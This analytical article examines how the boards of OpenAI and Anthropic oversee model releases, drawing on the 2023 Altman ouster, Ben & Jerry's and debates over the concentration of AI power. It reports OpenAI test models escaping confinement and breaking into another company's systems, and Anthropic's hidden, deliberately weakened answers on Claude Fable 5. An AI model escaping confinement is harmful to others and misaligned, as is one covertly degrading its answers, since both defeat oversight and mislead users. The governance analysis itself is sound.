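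Clause 20 lets the Attorney General hire experts to study such a proposal and bill the Foundation for their work. Both clauses concern corporate transactions, so neither requires OpenAI to give notice of a new model, and the Attorney General can't use clause 20 to charge the Foundation for experts to examine one. The notice requirement also doesn't give Bonta a veto. He would have three weeks to talk the Foundation out of a change or prepare to fight it in court.

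Jennings secured nearly the same commitments for Delaware, apart from the one about headquarters. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general also represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice described OpenAI's as "all of humanity". Members of the public can't sue the company's directors over the mission, but the attorney general can act on their behalf against the directors of the nonprofit above it.

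### If the committee thinks a model is unsafe

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that the company's new model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Given the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had received this rating. If OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had thought Astra too dangerous to release, could it have stopped the release?

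OpenAI's own staff would be the first to know of a safety problem with a model. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding when a model is safe enough to release, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges how dangerous a model is and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Company leaders then brief the Safety and Security Committee on the safety evaluations of major models, according to a 2024 report by Peters in The Verge. Kolter may also hear of problems at the company's board meetings. Altman left the committee in September 2024, according to *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024), but he runs the company that briefs it.

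Either Altman or a majority of the company's board could have held Astra back. If neither wanted to, the SSC could have forbidden the release. The committee has the final say on models such as Astra, according to Сизов (2026), *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

The committee's independence would depend on its members. In 2024 they were Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former trustee at Anthropic, joined in September 2026. If nobody has left, three of the five are also directors of the company. Assuming the committee decides by majority, Kolter and Christiano would need to persuade one of those three to stop a model.

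The company would probably obey an order from the committee to stop, because a public quarrel would be very damaging. If it refused, it would break its contract with the Foundation, which could sue, or replace the company's directors. Either step would probably need a vote of the Foundation's board, where those same directors hold nine of the eleven seats, so enforcing the order would depend mostly on the people resisting it.

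It is harder to hold the SSC to account when it stays silent, either because it misjudges the model or because it isn't told enough. The rest of the Foundation's board could step in, and in principle the attorneys general could too. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general can intervene if the SSC lets a dangerous model through for commercial reasons, because its members would be breaching their duty to the mission.

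But the attorneys general would have to find out in time to act. Senior people from the company must be available to meet California's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI warned in August that Astra might reach the Critical level, but it released the model within days of confirming that it did. An official waiting for the next quarterly meeting would have missed the decision. Proving that directors approved a model for the wrong reasons would take much longer, so the attorneys general are better placed to punish a bad release than to prevent one.

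### Two delays, by Kolter's account

In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the SSC had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had asked for more information before its final review many other times, and that these requests had also delayed models. Nobody had pushed back, he said.

This is the best public evidence that OpenAI's mission guardian has some effect, but it is thin. The coalition could not find out when or why the committee had asked for the delays. Kolter spoke of requests, not orders, and if nobody resisted them, the committee's legal power to enforce a delay has not been tested. Managers may have complied because they respect the committee, or because it asked only for delays that caused them little trouble. Knowing how long the delays lasted, and what OpenAI changed during them, would help show which.

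### What the critics found

Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the restructuring, checked 20 of OpenAI's commitments in September 2026. It judged that OpenAI was keeping five and presumed that it was keeping eight more, often because nothing public suggested otherwise. It called none plainly broken but marked three as potentially broken: the rule that safety decisions consider only the mission, the duty to give the Foundation adequate resources, and the requirement that most of the company's directors be independent. The remaining four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

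Its complaint about resources was that the Foundation appeared to have nobody dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly for grants and general operations, and had no chief executive. That left the SSC's oversight to part-time directors. The agreement covering support from OpenAI is not public, so the company may have provided help without announcing it.

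If the SSC does lack staff, the Foundation's directors bear much of the responsibility. Clause 13 of the California memorandum requires the company to lend the Foundation the people and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, so the directors could demand staff for the SSC at any time.

Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the public benefit corporation, may not think the nonprofit needs its own safety research staff. At the Musk trial, a lawyer asked whether it had any. Taylor replied that the public benefit corporation "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders had forgotten the Foundation's duty to oversee. His answer is weak evidence of that, because the question was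 about research. A committee can supervise safety work without doing any, just as an audit committee doesn't keep the accounts. But audit committees can usually call on outside auditors, and OpenAI hasn't described anything similar for its Safety and Security Committee.

The coalition counted six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, had joined both boards in July. Both banks are OpenAI customers. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked the appointments to plans for a share sale. Taylor's company, Sierra, builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.

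Some of these ties are more worrying than others. A bank that buys OpenAI's software has little reason to want an unsafe model rushed out, whereas a supplier profits directly when OpenAI grows. The *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy scorecard published a year after the restructuring, reports that Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Nobody counts Altman as independent, but he sits on the company's board, which decides under clause 15 whether a director's outside interests are disqualifying.

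The most serious doubts came from an actual failure. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped confinement and broken into another company's systems, about two months after staff first noticed signs of trouble. *Not For Private Gain* could not establish whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) about those signs.

The committee's best-known power did not help here, because the harm came from models that OpenAI was still developing. The SSC's remit includes development, so it could presumably have demanded changes to the testing if it had known enough to ask. To prevent such an accident, a committee needs regular information from inside the company, because a briefing before each major release comes too late.

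OpenAI has said that the SSC will oversee its investigation of the incident. This fits the committee's role, but the incident also raises the question of how well the SSC was supervising the company. California's Attorney General is investigating separately, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

The Preparedness Framework was also out of date. OpenAI had last revised it in April 2025, before the restructuring, so it did not mention the SSC's power to stop a release or that OpenAI now had two boards. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI had rated Astra Critical before writing down the safeguards such a model needs. OpenAI had paused some of Astra's training in the meantime and promised in August to update the framework. The pause counts in OpenAI's favour, but a policy written after a danger appears can't do much to guide the people who first have to deal with it.

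### OpenAI's answer, and the October deadlines

OpenAI came closest to replying on 9 September, when the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano was joining its board and the SSC. The Foundation described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate, and argued that its governance was "stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". It also credited the two attorneys general with strengthening the structure.

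Christiano's appointment answers one criticism by giving the SSC a second member who can question OpenAI's researchers on technical details. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, later founded a research centre on the subject, and has evaluated frontier models for the American government. His appointment does less to address staffing, because he too is a board member and not a full-time employee of the committee.

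In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He was encouraged that his new colleagues took the problem seriously, but added that outsiders should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

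By that standard, the SSC has given outsiders little information. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent safety incidents by the time Christiano joined, and OpenAI did not answer when TechCrunch asked what he thought of the company's approach to safety after the incidents, Сизов reported.

Christiano holds only a non-voting observer's seat on the company's board, so he became the second nonprofit-only director about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that this met the requirement, but calls it the bare minimum. Even that is arguable, because California's clause refers to a "current" nonprofit director, which might mean that someone already on the board in October 2025 had to give up a seat at the company. Delaware asked only for two directors who serve just the nonprofit, and OpenAI now has them. The practical difference is small, since nine of eleven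 directors overlap today and eight of ten would have overlapped if an existing director had given up a company seat instead.

It is less clear whether OpenAI has complied with the reporting requirement. The Not For Private Gain coalition expected the first annual report around late October 2026. None had appeared by early September, and OpenAI may not have published one since. The memorandum gives no date for the first report, so OpenAI might argue that it has until the end of the year. The coalition wanted the report to cover when the SSC had used its powers, what staff it had, and how it had learned of the incidents.

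### What a public offering could change

OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a share sale in June 2026, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026), and its finance chief told staff in August that it would be public in 2027 or sooner. Selling shares would not by itself take away any of the Foundation's rights. Under clause 7 of the memorandum, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to sell itself, to change its mission, or to alter its charter in a way that singles out the Class N shares for harm. It also needs approval to create new stock that votes on directors, except for some shares issued in acquisitions, so investors in a share sale would get a say over the board only if the Foundation agreed.

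The Foundation could agree to give up its Class N shares, because clause 2 leaves that decision, "if ever", to its board. Investors who dislike buying shares in a company that a charity controls may press the board to do this, and most of the board's members would also be directors of the company seeking the investment. As Foundation directors they would have to act for the mission, and clause 21 requires them to take annual training on the difference between their two sets of duties. The attorneys general would presumably get their 21 days' notice, since giving up the shares would change who controls the company.

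An offering would also dilute the Foundation's ordinary stake. If that stake fell to 15%, about 78% of the other shareholders' votes would be enough to remove a director, compared with 90% at the restructuring. Shareholders still couldn't choose the successor, but directors might be more reluctant to support an expensive delay.

The SSC's approval right is in a contract between the Foundation and the company, so a share sale would not necessarily affect it. The two boards could agree to weaken the right, but they would have to notify California first. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both this right and the Foundation's power over directors will remain in place.

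If OpenAI goes public, it might also have to disclose the SSC's contract. Companies that sell shares in the United States generally have to file their important agreements, as Anthropic did with its Trust Agreement. Outsiders could then see which of OpenAI's decisions need the committee's approval.

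## Can a mission guardian overrule a chief executive in practice?

The best-known attempt by a mission guardian to overrule the chief executive of a frontier AI company came in November 2023, when the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman. They had the legal power to do so, but within five days they agreed to reinstate him.

### Five days in November 2023

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, reconstruct the episode from press reports. On the morning of 17 November, three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI. They were Altman, Greg Brockman (the chair) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist). Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were from outside the company.

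At noon Sutskever and the three outside directors told Altman on a video call that they were removing him as chief executive and director. Their public statement said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for them to do their job, but it gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned in protest.

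Microsoft, which held 49% of OpenAI's for-profit arm, learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes before the public did. It publicly backed the new leadership but privately pressed for Altman's return. Thrive Capital and other investors also pressed for his return. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One of them replied that destroying the company "could be consistent with the board's mission".

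On 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. The next day 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. The signatories included Murati and Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

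The board gave in on 22 November and reinstated Altman as chief executive, though he did not get his board seat back until March 2024. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed. Two new directors joined D'Angelo, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

People still disagree about why the board acted. Fried and Reiter think safety worries were at least part of the reason. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power*, points out that an independent review attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust instead. The two explanations overlap, since directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them can't judge whether the company is being careful. But if the review is right, the episode didn't test whether a guardian could stop a dangerous model.

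### What gave way

The board clearly had the right to dismiss Altman. Investors could not legally remove the directors, and OpenAI had warned investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Four directors remained after Altman and Brockman left, so the other three still had a majority when Sutskever changed sides.

The board could choose a chief executive, but it could not make 700 people work for one. A threat by a whole workforce to quit is usually hard to believe because so many people can rarely find jobs together, but Microsoft's offer to hire them made this one believable. If the directors had held out, they might have kept legal control of a company with about 70 employees left.

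The reasons so many people signed are less clear. Employees with equity in OpenAI stood to lose money if it collapsed. Many were presumably loyal to Altman, and the board had given the rest little reason to change their minds. Murati, whom the board had appointed to succeed him, signed the letter against it three days later. Directors who want to dismiss a popular chief executive probably need evidence they can show to the staff and a successor who will stand by the decision.

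Halting one model would affect employees much less than removing the chief executive, because they could keep working for the same leader. That may be why OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, according to its chair, met no resistance when it twice requested a delay.

### Ben & Jerry's against Unilever

Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, found only one earlier company, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose guardians could override investors to pursue a mission sharply at odds with profit. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an eleven-seat board on which nine directors would choose their own successors. These independent directors had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and brand integrity, and they could block uses of the trademark. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations.

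In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's independent directors decided, over Unilever's objections, that the company would announce an end to sales in the Israeli-occupied territories. Ben & Jerry's told its Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, that his licence would not continue after 2022. Israeli law doesn't allow a company to sell in Israel while refusing to sell in the territories, so the decision would in effect have ended Zinger's sales in both.

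Alan Jope, Unilever's chief executive, at first acknowledged the directors' authority. In a letter quoted in The New York Sun's *Ben & Jerry’s Offers Textbook Case of the Consequences of ‘Stakeholder Capitalism’*, he wrote that Unilever had "always recognized the right of the brand and its independent board" to make decisions in line with the social mission. Fried and Reiter think he conceded too much. They argue that the historical mission covered matters such as sustainability and charity, and that the company's charter required it to be nonpartisan.

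The announcement was expensive for Unilever. At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its stock. Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion, but the boycott can't account for the whole loss because the company also published disappointing results at about that time.

In June 2022 Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit by giving him the rights to sell the ice cream indefinitely in Israel and the territories, under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The independent directors had tried to end his licence, but the settlement made him an owner. They sued Unilever for breaking the acquisition agreement but settled that December, so no court gave a final ruling on their claim. In that settlement Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups and agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian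 farmers. The two sides were soon fighting over those promises as well.

Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new parent imposed a retroactive nine-year term limit that removed the board's chair and two other independent directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the parent's code of conduct, which left only the parent's two appointees on the board. The former directors are challenging the changes in court.

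*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, draws nearly the opposite lesson from Ben & Jerry's. It argues that the structure left the social mission exposed to a parent company with different motives and nothing to restrain it, and that the law should impose duties on such parents. Both readings fit the facts, because the independent directors had enough power to start a damaging fight but Unilever controlled the business.

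### Too little power, or too much

Most critics of mission guardians expect them to do too little, because a company that needs money has to please investors, business partners and staff. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much. A company can reward directors for raising profits, but it has no comparable way to reward them for benefiting humanity, and investors can't dismiss the guardians. Fried and Reiter call such guardians "agents without principals" and warn of "Ben & Jerry's risk", the danger that they may both harm investors and defeat their own purpose.

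Ben & Jerry's is the stronger example, because its directors ended up with the sales they had tried to stop. (Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.) OpenAI fits less well, because its investors' trouble lasted only a week and the company later became far more valuable. Altman's return also left him in the job he would have held if the board had done nothing.

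The mission may still have suffered. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. Sutskever and Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among OpenAI's more safety-minded researchers, later left to found competing companies. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, quotes Fried as saying that "overall safety has been harmed" by the attempt, or seems to have been. This is hard to establish, because both researchers had signed the letter demanding Altman's return and might have left anyway. It is also unclear whether the world is less safe because they do their work elsewhere.

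### A way to remove the guardians

A failsafe let a supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders rewrite the Long-Term Benefit Trust's terms. Fried and Reiter, writing in May 2026, call it a "kill switch." Investors could presumably have used it at that time to dismiss the trustees and the directors the trustees had chosen.

Fried and Reiter think this makes the design more workable because the switch would seldom have to be used. Trustees who know that investors can remove them will avoid anything that nearly all investors would strongly oppose, and disputes will end in compromise before they become crises. Fried and Reiter argue that if humanity were in real danger, investors would probably not object to caution, and any who did might fear public anger or government intervention. They expect investors to use the switch mainly against unreasonable trustees.

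Critics of the failsafe object that it lets investors overrule the Trust when *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* says the whole point of the Trust is to act against the interests of "massively incentivized stakeholders". If the trustees' directors wanted to hold back a model and the delay would cost the company $1 billion, investors might grumble and accept it, but at $200 billion they would have good reason to organise a supermajority. The models that would earn the most may also be the most capable, and therefore the most dangerous, so trustees who back down whenever investors care enough would protect the public only when a delay cost investors relatively little.

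Fried and Reiter accept part of this, writing that the kill switch makes the trustees more likely to do too little. The disagreement is about whether investors would recognise a serious danger. Often they wouldn't, because most of the evidence about an unreleased model is inside the company and experts may read it differently. Even OpenAI's employees, who knew far more than its investors did, overwhelmingly sided against the board.

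Removing the switch might not make trustees secure, though. OpenAI's directors faced no such switch, and most of them were still forced out in less than a week.

Anthropic's public offering has since weakened Fried and Reiter's argument. The power to override the Trust has apparently passed to the founders and employees, so the trustees have less reason to fear investors and more reason to fear the chief executive, his co-founders and the staff. Their position is uncomfortably close to that of OpenAI's board in 2023, when the staff and the chief executive defeated it.

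The directors chosen by the Trust gained some voting power before the offering. Under the charter that Fried and Reiter examined, certain decisions could require either the agreement of a director elected by investors or the votes of 61% of the board. That meant five of the seven directors, and the Trust elects four, so its directors could not reach the threshold alone. loops found that the amended charter no longer contained this rule.

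### What each side predicts

Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will choose to install guardians whom investors can't remove. Gioino notes that Sutskever and Murati installed none in their own companies. Fried and Reiter expect little trouble at OpenAI in the short run, because the present directors were presumably chosen to behave differently from the old ones, but they expect the risk to grow over the decades as people and politics change. Fried also told Gioino that OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreement if the structure makes it hard to sell shares at a good price.

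Critics of the Trust predict that it will never do anything that the people able to override it strongly dislike. For Anthropic, Fried and Reiter's forecast is almost the same. Both sides expect no public fight, but the critics think the trustees will be timid, while Fried and Reiter think they will be sensible, so ten years without a public fight would not show which side was right.

Three companies are also too few to support a general rule. Even if only one such arrangement in five ever broke down, there would be about a 10% chance of two or more breakdowns among three companies. The companies have little in common besides their guardians, and Ben & Jerry's went two decades without an open conflict. Fried and Reiter don't claim that guardians always fail. They list several possible reasons why Anthropic has avoided a crisis, including its youth and the particular people in charge, and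 say they don't know which is correct.

### Influence without a public fight

Guardians may have more effect in private. In 2008 Ben & Jerry's chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The independent directors later said in court papers that they had objected on behalf of the social mission and that Unilever had agreed to keep the factory open. If their account is right, they overruled management thirteen years before the public dispute, probably without many customers noticing.

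The most obvious candidate for a similar case at Anthropic is Mythos, a model that the company at first considered too dangerous to release. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) dates that release to 9 June 2026. Dario Amodei later said that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026).

The trustees may have encouraged this caution. Defenders of the Trust say that trustees receive reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before Anthropic releases it, which would have given them a chance to argue for a limited release. But Amodei has defended the delay as an example of Anthropic's own approach to safety, so he may have wanted to wait without any persuasion from the trustees. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes hold a model back, but not that the trustees can make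 it do so.

The trustees have made limited use of their power to choose directors, which they certainly have. The charter entitled them to elect a majority of the board once Anthropic had raised $6 billion, and Fried and Reiter note that it quickly raised far more. But Anthropic did not announce that directors chosen by the Trust made up a majority until 14 April 2026, according to Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the Trust's influence. That majority ended less than seven weeks later, when Jay Kreps resigned in May.

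Trustees cannot have a financial stake in Anthropic, a rule meant to keep their judgment independent, but the prospect of a senior job there could affect their judgment just as much as shares could. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined the Trust in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, Kahn reports. Nothing suggests that he was lenient with the company as a trustee.

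DeepMind's leaders tried and failed to get formal independence from Google. After Google bought the laboratory in 2014, DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, arguing that a single corporation should not control the powerful AI they hoped to build. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group. Ben & Jerry's had won its independent board as part of its sale to Unilever, when it still had bargaining power, whereas DeepMind's founders were asking an owner to give up control it already had.

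### How an outsider could tell influence from ceremony

Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that "it’s really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to publish so little about it.

The most useful evidence would be a record of what management planned before the guardians intervened and what it did afterwards. The Waterbury factory case comes close, but the account is from one side of a lawsuit. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether management ever planned to release Mythos earlier.

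Anthropic could supply such evidence without revealing much sensitive information. It could publish the trustees' advice about a year after they gave it, with dates, and say whether management followed it. Disagreements would be especially informative, even ones the trustees lost. If the trustees had always agreed with management, readers would still have to guess whether the trustees had examined the decisions closely.

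It is also unclear which decisions reach the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement for management to defer to Anthropic's board on releasing a risky model. If management can release a model without a board vote, the Trust's four directors may not be able to object until the model is in use.

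Appointments are easier to watch, because outsiders can see how long Anthropic's trustees leave a board seat empty, whether they ever replace a director who sides with management, and whether they choose anyone who has publicly criticised the company. Outsiders could also ask whether the trustees have their own staff and can speak to the company's safety researchers without a manager present.

Anthropic's stock market listing should make some boardroom conflicts more visible. American securities rules require a listed company to disclose when a director resigns over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, and to file any letter the director writes about it. Kreps resigned too early for these rules to apply. The rules don't cover the trustees, so if one resigned in protest, the public might learn the reason only if that trustee chose to speak.

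## Do safety-focused companies concentrate power, or would it be concentrated without them?

Some critics of Anthropic and OpenAI would object even if the companies had better boards. Some of them think a private company shouldn't decide who may use the most capable AI, however carefully it decides. Others say the companies' warnings about danger keep competitors out, or that the companies sped up a race to build AI that they claimed to fear. The companies reply that AI tends to concentrate power with or without them, because it runs on scarce and expensive hardware.

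### How seriously experts take the problem

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 to compare 24 risks over the next five years. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own.

The experts gave "power centralization" an average severity of 3.47 out of 5, close to the top score of 3.49. They put the chance of catastrophic harm from it at 18% if companies and governments continued as they were, with a 95% confidence interval of 12.1% to 24.8%. They still put it at 11% if practical, cost-effective countermeasures were taken. When the researchers asked everyone to pick three top concerns, 23.5% included power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

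The definition behind the 18% figure covered the unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as concentrated power, so an expert worried mainly about inequality could have given the risk a high rating. It also covered any group with powerful AI, which could include a government. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or something as grave as the global collapse of democracy. $100 billion is not a high threshold in an industry where one company is worth $1.4 trillion. The researchers caution that the percentages summarise beliefs and aren't calibrated forecasts.

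The same experts rated racing between developers as severe as anything on the list. They put the chance that it would lead to catastrophe at 16.6%, falling to 7% with countermeasures, so they apparently thought racing was easier to fix than concentration. Breaking up a concentrated industry could also make racing worse by leaving more companies in competition. The study didn't cover whether companies founded for safety make either problem better or worse.

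### Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with a restriction that users could not see. The company had added "interventions that limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Anthropic has since replaced the description containing that phrase, but Willison (2026) preserved the original.

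A person who asked for such help could get a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. With Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards, by contrast, users saw a notice when a less powerful model took over. Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

Researchers and developers objected within hours, and the next day Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, records the new version on 11 June. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request now goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal with a reason.

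Andrew Ng, who once led the Google Brain research team, pointed out in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026) that Anthropic gave up the secrecy but still restricted Fable from using its newest capabilities to help people build rival models.

Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* used the episode to make a broader case for open access. He argued that a company that controls the frontier can start to see itself as the governor of a technology and not just one of its builders. He objected less to Anthropic's choice than to the way it "assumed the decision was theirs to make". He accepted that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But he thought that safety depends on correcting errors, and that fewer people will find the errors if only employees of a few secretive companies can work on the best systems.

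Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, made an objection that is harder to answer. Goldman quotes him pointing out that Anthropic could still use its top model for its own frontier research while denying that use to everyone else. Anthropic said it worried that Fable would speed up developers with weaker safeguards than its own, but that it was uncertain how serious the risk was. Even if the worry is justified, Anthropic was judging the safeguards of competitors it stood to gain from holding back. And if the danger is the overall pace of AI development, Anthropic's own use of the model adds to it.

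Anthropic has a reasonable defence on some points. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The restriction was also narrower than some of the complaints suggested. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, wrote as though people applying AI to cancer would lose the model's help, but the safeguard targeted the systems for training frontier models. Anthropic admitted, however, that it would sometimes block harmless requests. The company also could not have avoided making a decision, since an unrestricted release would have imposed its judgment on everyone too.

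Konwinski co-founded Databricks, which sells tools for building AI systems, and the AI search company Perplexity. Ng runs a fund that starts AI companies. Both have a commercial interest in wide access to frontier models, though Anthropic has a larger one in limiting what rivals can do with Fable.

Konwinski proposes an alternative, a "research commons" in which universities, companies and public funders would pool enough computing power and talent to work at the frontier. He concedes that it could not match the budgets of the largest laboratories, but hopes that having fewer resources would lead its researchers to ideas those laboratories overlook. A commons would give independent researchers a place to work. But if it trained a model that was dangerous in the wrong hands, somebody there would still have to decide who could use it.

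### When does a company's policy become private government?

Every business sets terms for its customers, but this is more troubling when the decisions matter to society and the people affected can't easily negotiate them. Marciniak (2026) uses the term "private governance" for such decisions in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, a review of research on AI and human rights in the European Union. Marciniak considers the risk to rights greatest when a service is important to economic or social life, its provider is hard to replace, the provider's decisions are opaque, and nobody can get an effective review of them.

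A university researcher might have wanted Fable's help in building a system to train large language models. That help would have mattered to the researcher, though not to most of the public. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, found that Fable beat nearly every other public model by a considerable margin, so switching would have put the researcher at a disadvantage. The researcher could still have switched, because OpenAI and Google sold strong models too. OpenAI's terms also forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competitors, but a contract term doesn't secretly make the answers worse.

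Anthropic had disclosed the policy in a 319-page document, but at first even a researcher who had read it couldn't tell whether a particular answer had been weakened. Nobody could contest a decision to weaken an answer, because they didn't know it had been made. Since the change, users at least learn when the safeguard has triggered.

Effective review is still missing. Anthropic planned to give vetted biologists access to capabilities that Fable blocks, but it mentions no equivalent in its description of the limits on AI development. Public anger worked quickly as a kind of review in June, but it worked because well-known researchers complained, and a doctoral student whose request is wrongly blocked can't count on that.

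For a few days and for a small group of users, two of Marciniak's conditions clearly held and the other two partly held. The case is much milder now that the opacity is mostly gone. Anthropic will be harder to replace if its lead grows or its rivals adopt the same restriction.

### Do warnings about danger keep competitors out?

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape, to their own advantage, the rules meant to restrain them. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser, accuses Amodei of pursuing it. On this view, Anthropic frightens the government into passing strict rules that only a company like Anthropic can easily follow, so startups and free models disappear. In 2023 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, similarly accused Amodei, Altman and Hassabis of lobbying that would leave a few companies in control of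 AI. Meta was then giving its models away and stood to lose from rules against doing so. Sacks invests in technology companies, which generally do better with fewer rules.

Safety rules could plausibly concentrate power by burdening small companies more than large ones. If a rule cost every company $10 million a year, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 2% of it on compliance. Anthropic, which was bringing in revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year by August 2026, would spend about 0.015%.

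The evidence about Amodei's intentions is much weaker and shouldn't count for much, because it is second-hand and comes from anonymous sources. The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast in August that trusted people had told him Amodei thought Anthropic might become "the only private company in the world". An Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Baker later thanked someone on X for correcting the story, but said that many people believed it because it matched Amodei's public messaging.

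Amodei answered the charge in a post on 15 August. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, noted that the post was unusually long for someone who mostly stays off social media. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. His main example was SB 53, a California law on AI safety disclosures that Anthropic supported and that he said completely exempts companies below $500 million. That slightly overstates the exemption, because although the heaviest duties start at $500 million in revenue, anyone who trains a model with enough computing power has some obligations.

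The policies in the table come from that post and from a statement on open-weight models that Anthropic published in July. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another.

| Policy | Anthropic's position | Likely effect on Anthropic's business |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Supported | A cost, which its main rivals also bear |
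| SB 1047, a stricter California bill vetoed in 2024 | Ambivalent, and wanted more small companies exempt | A cost |
| Tougher tests for the most capable models than for others | Supports | Slows Anthropic more than companies catching up |
| Mandatory tests for capable open-weight models | Supports | Could keep some free competitors off the market |
| A ban on open-weight models | Opposes | Would have removed free competitors |
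| Limits on chip sales to China | Supports | Holds back Chinese competitors |
| Action against large-scale distillation | Supports | Makes its models harder to copy |

Anthropic doesn't back every policy that would help it. Reports in July suggested that American officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, and Anthropic came out against one. But the bottom two rows fit its commercial interest very well. Amodei supports them because authoritarian governments could use powerful AI for military dominance and repression, a view he could sincerely hold while also profiting from it.

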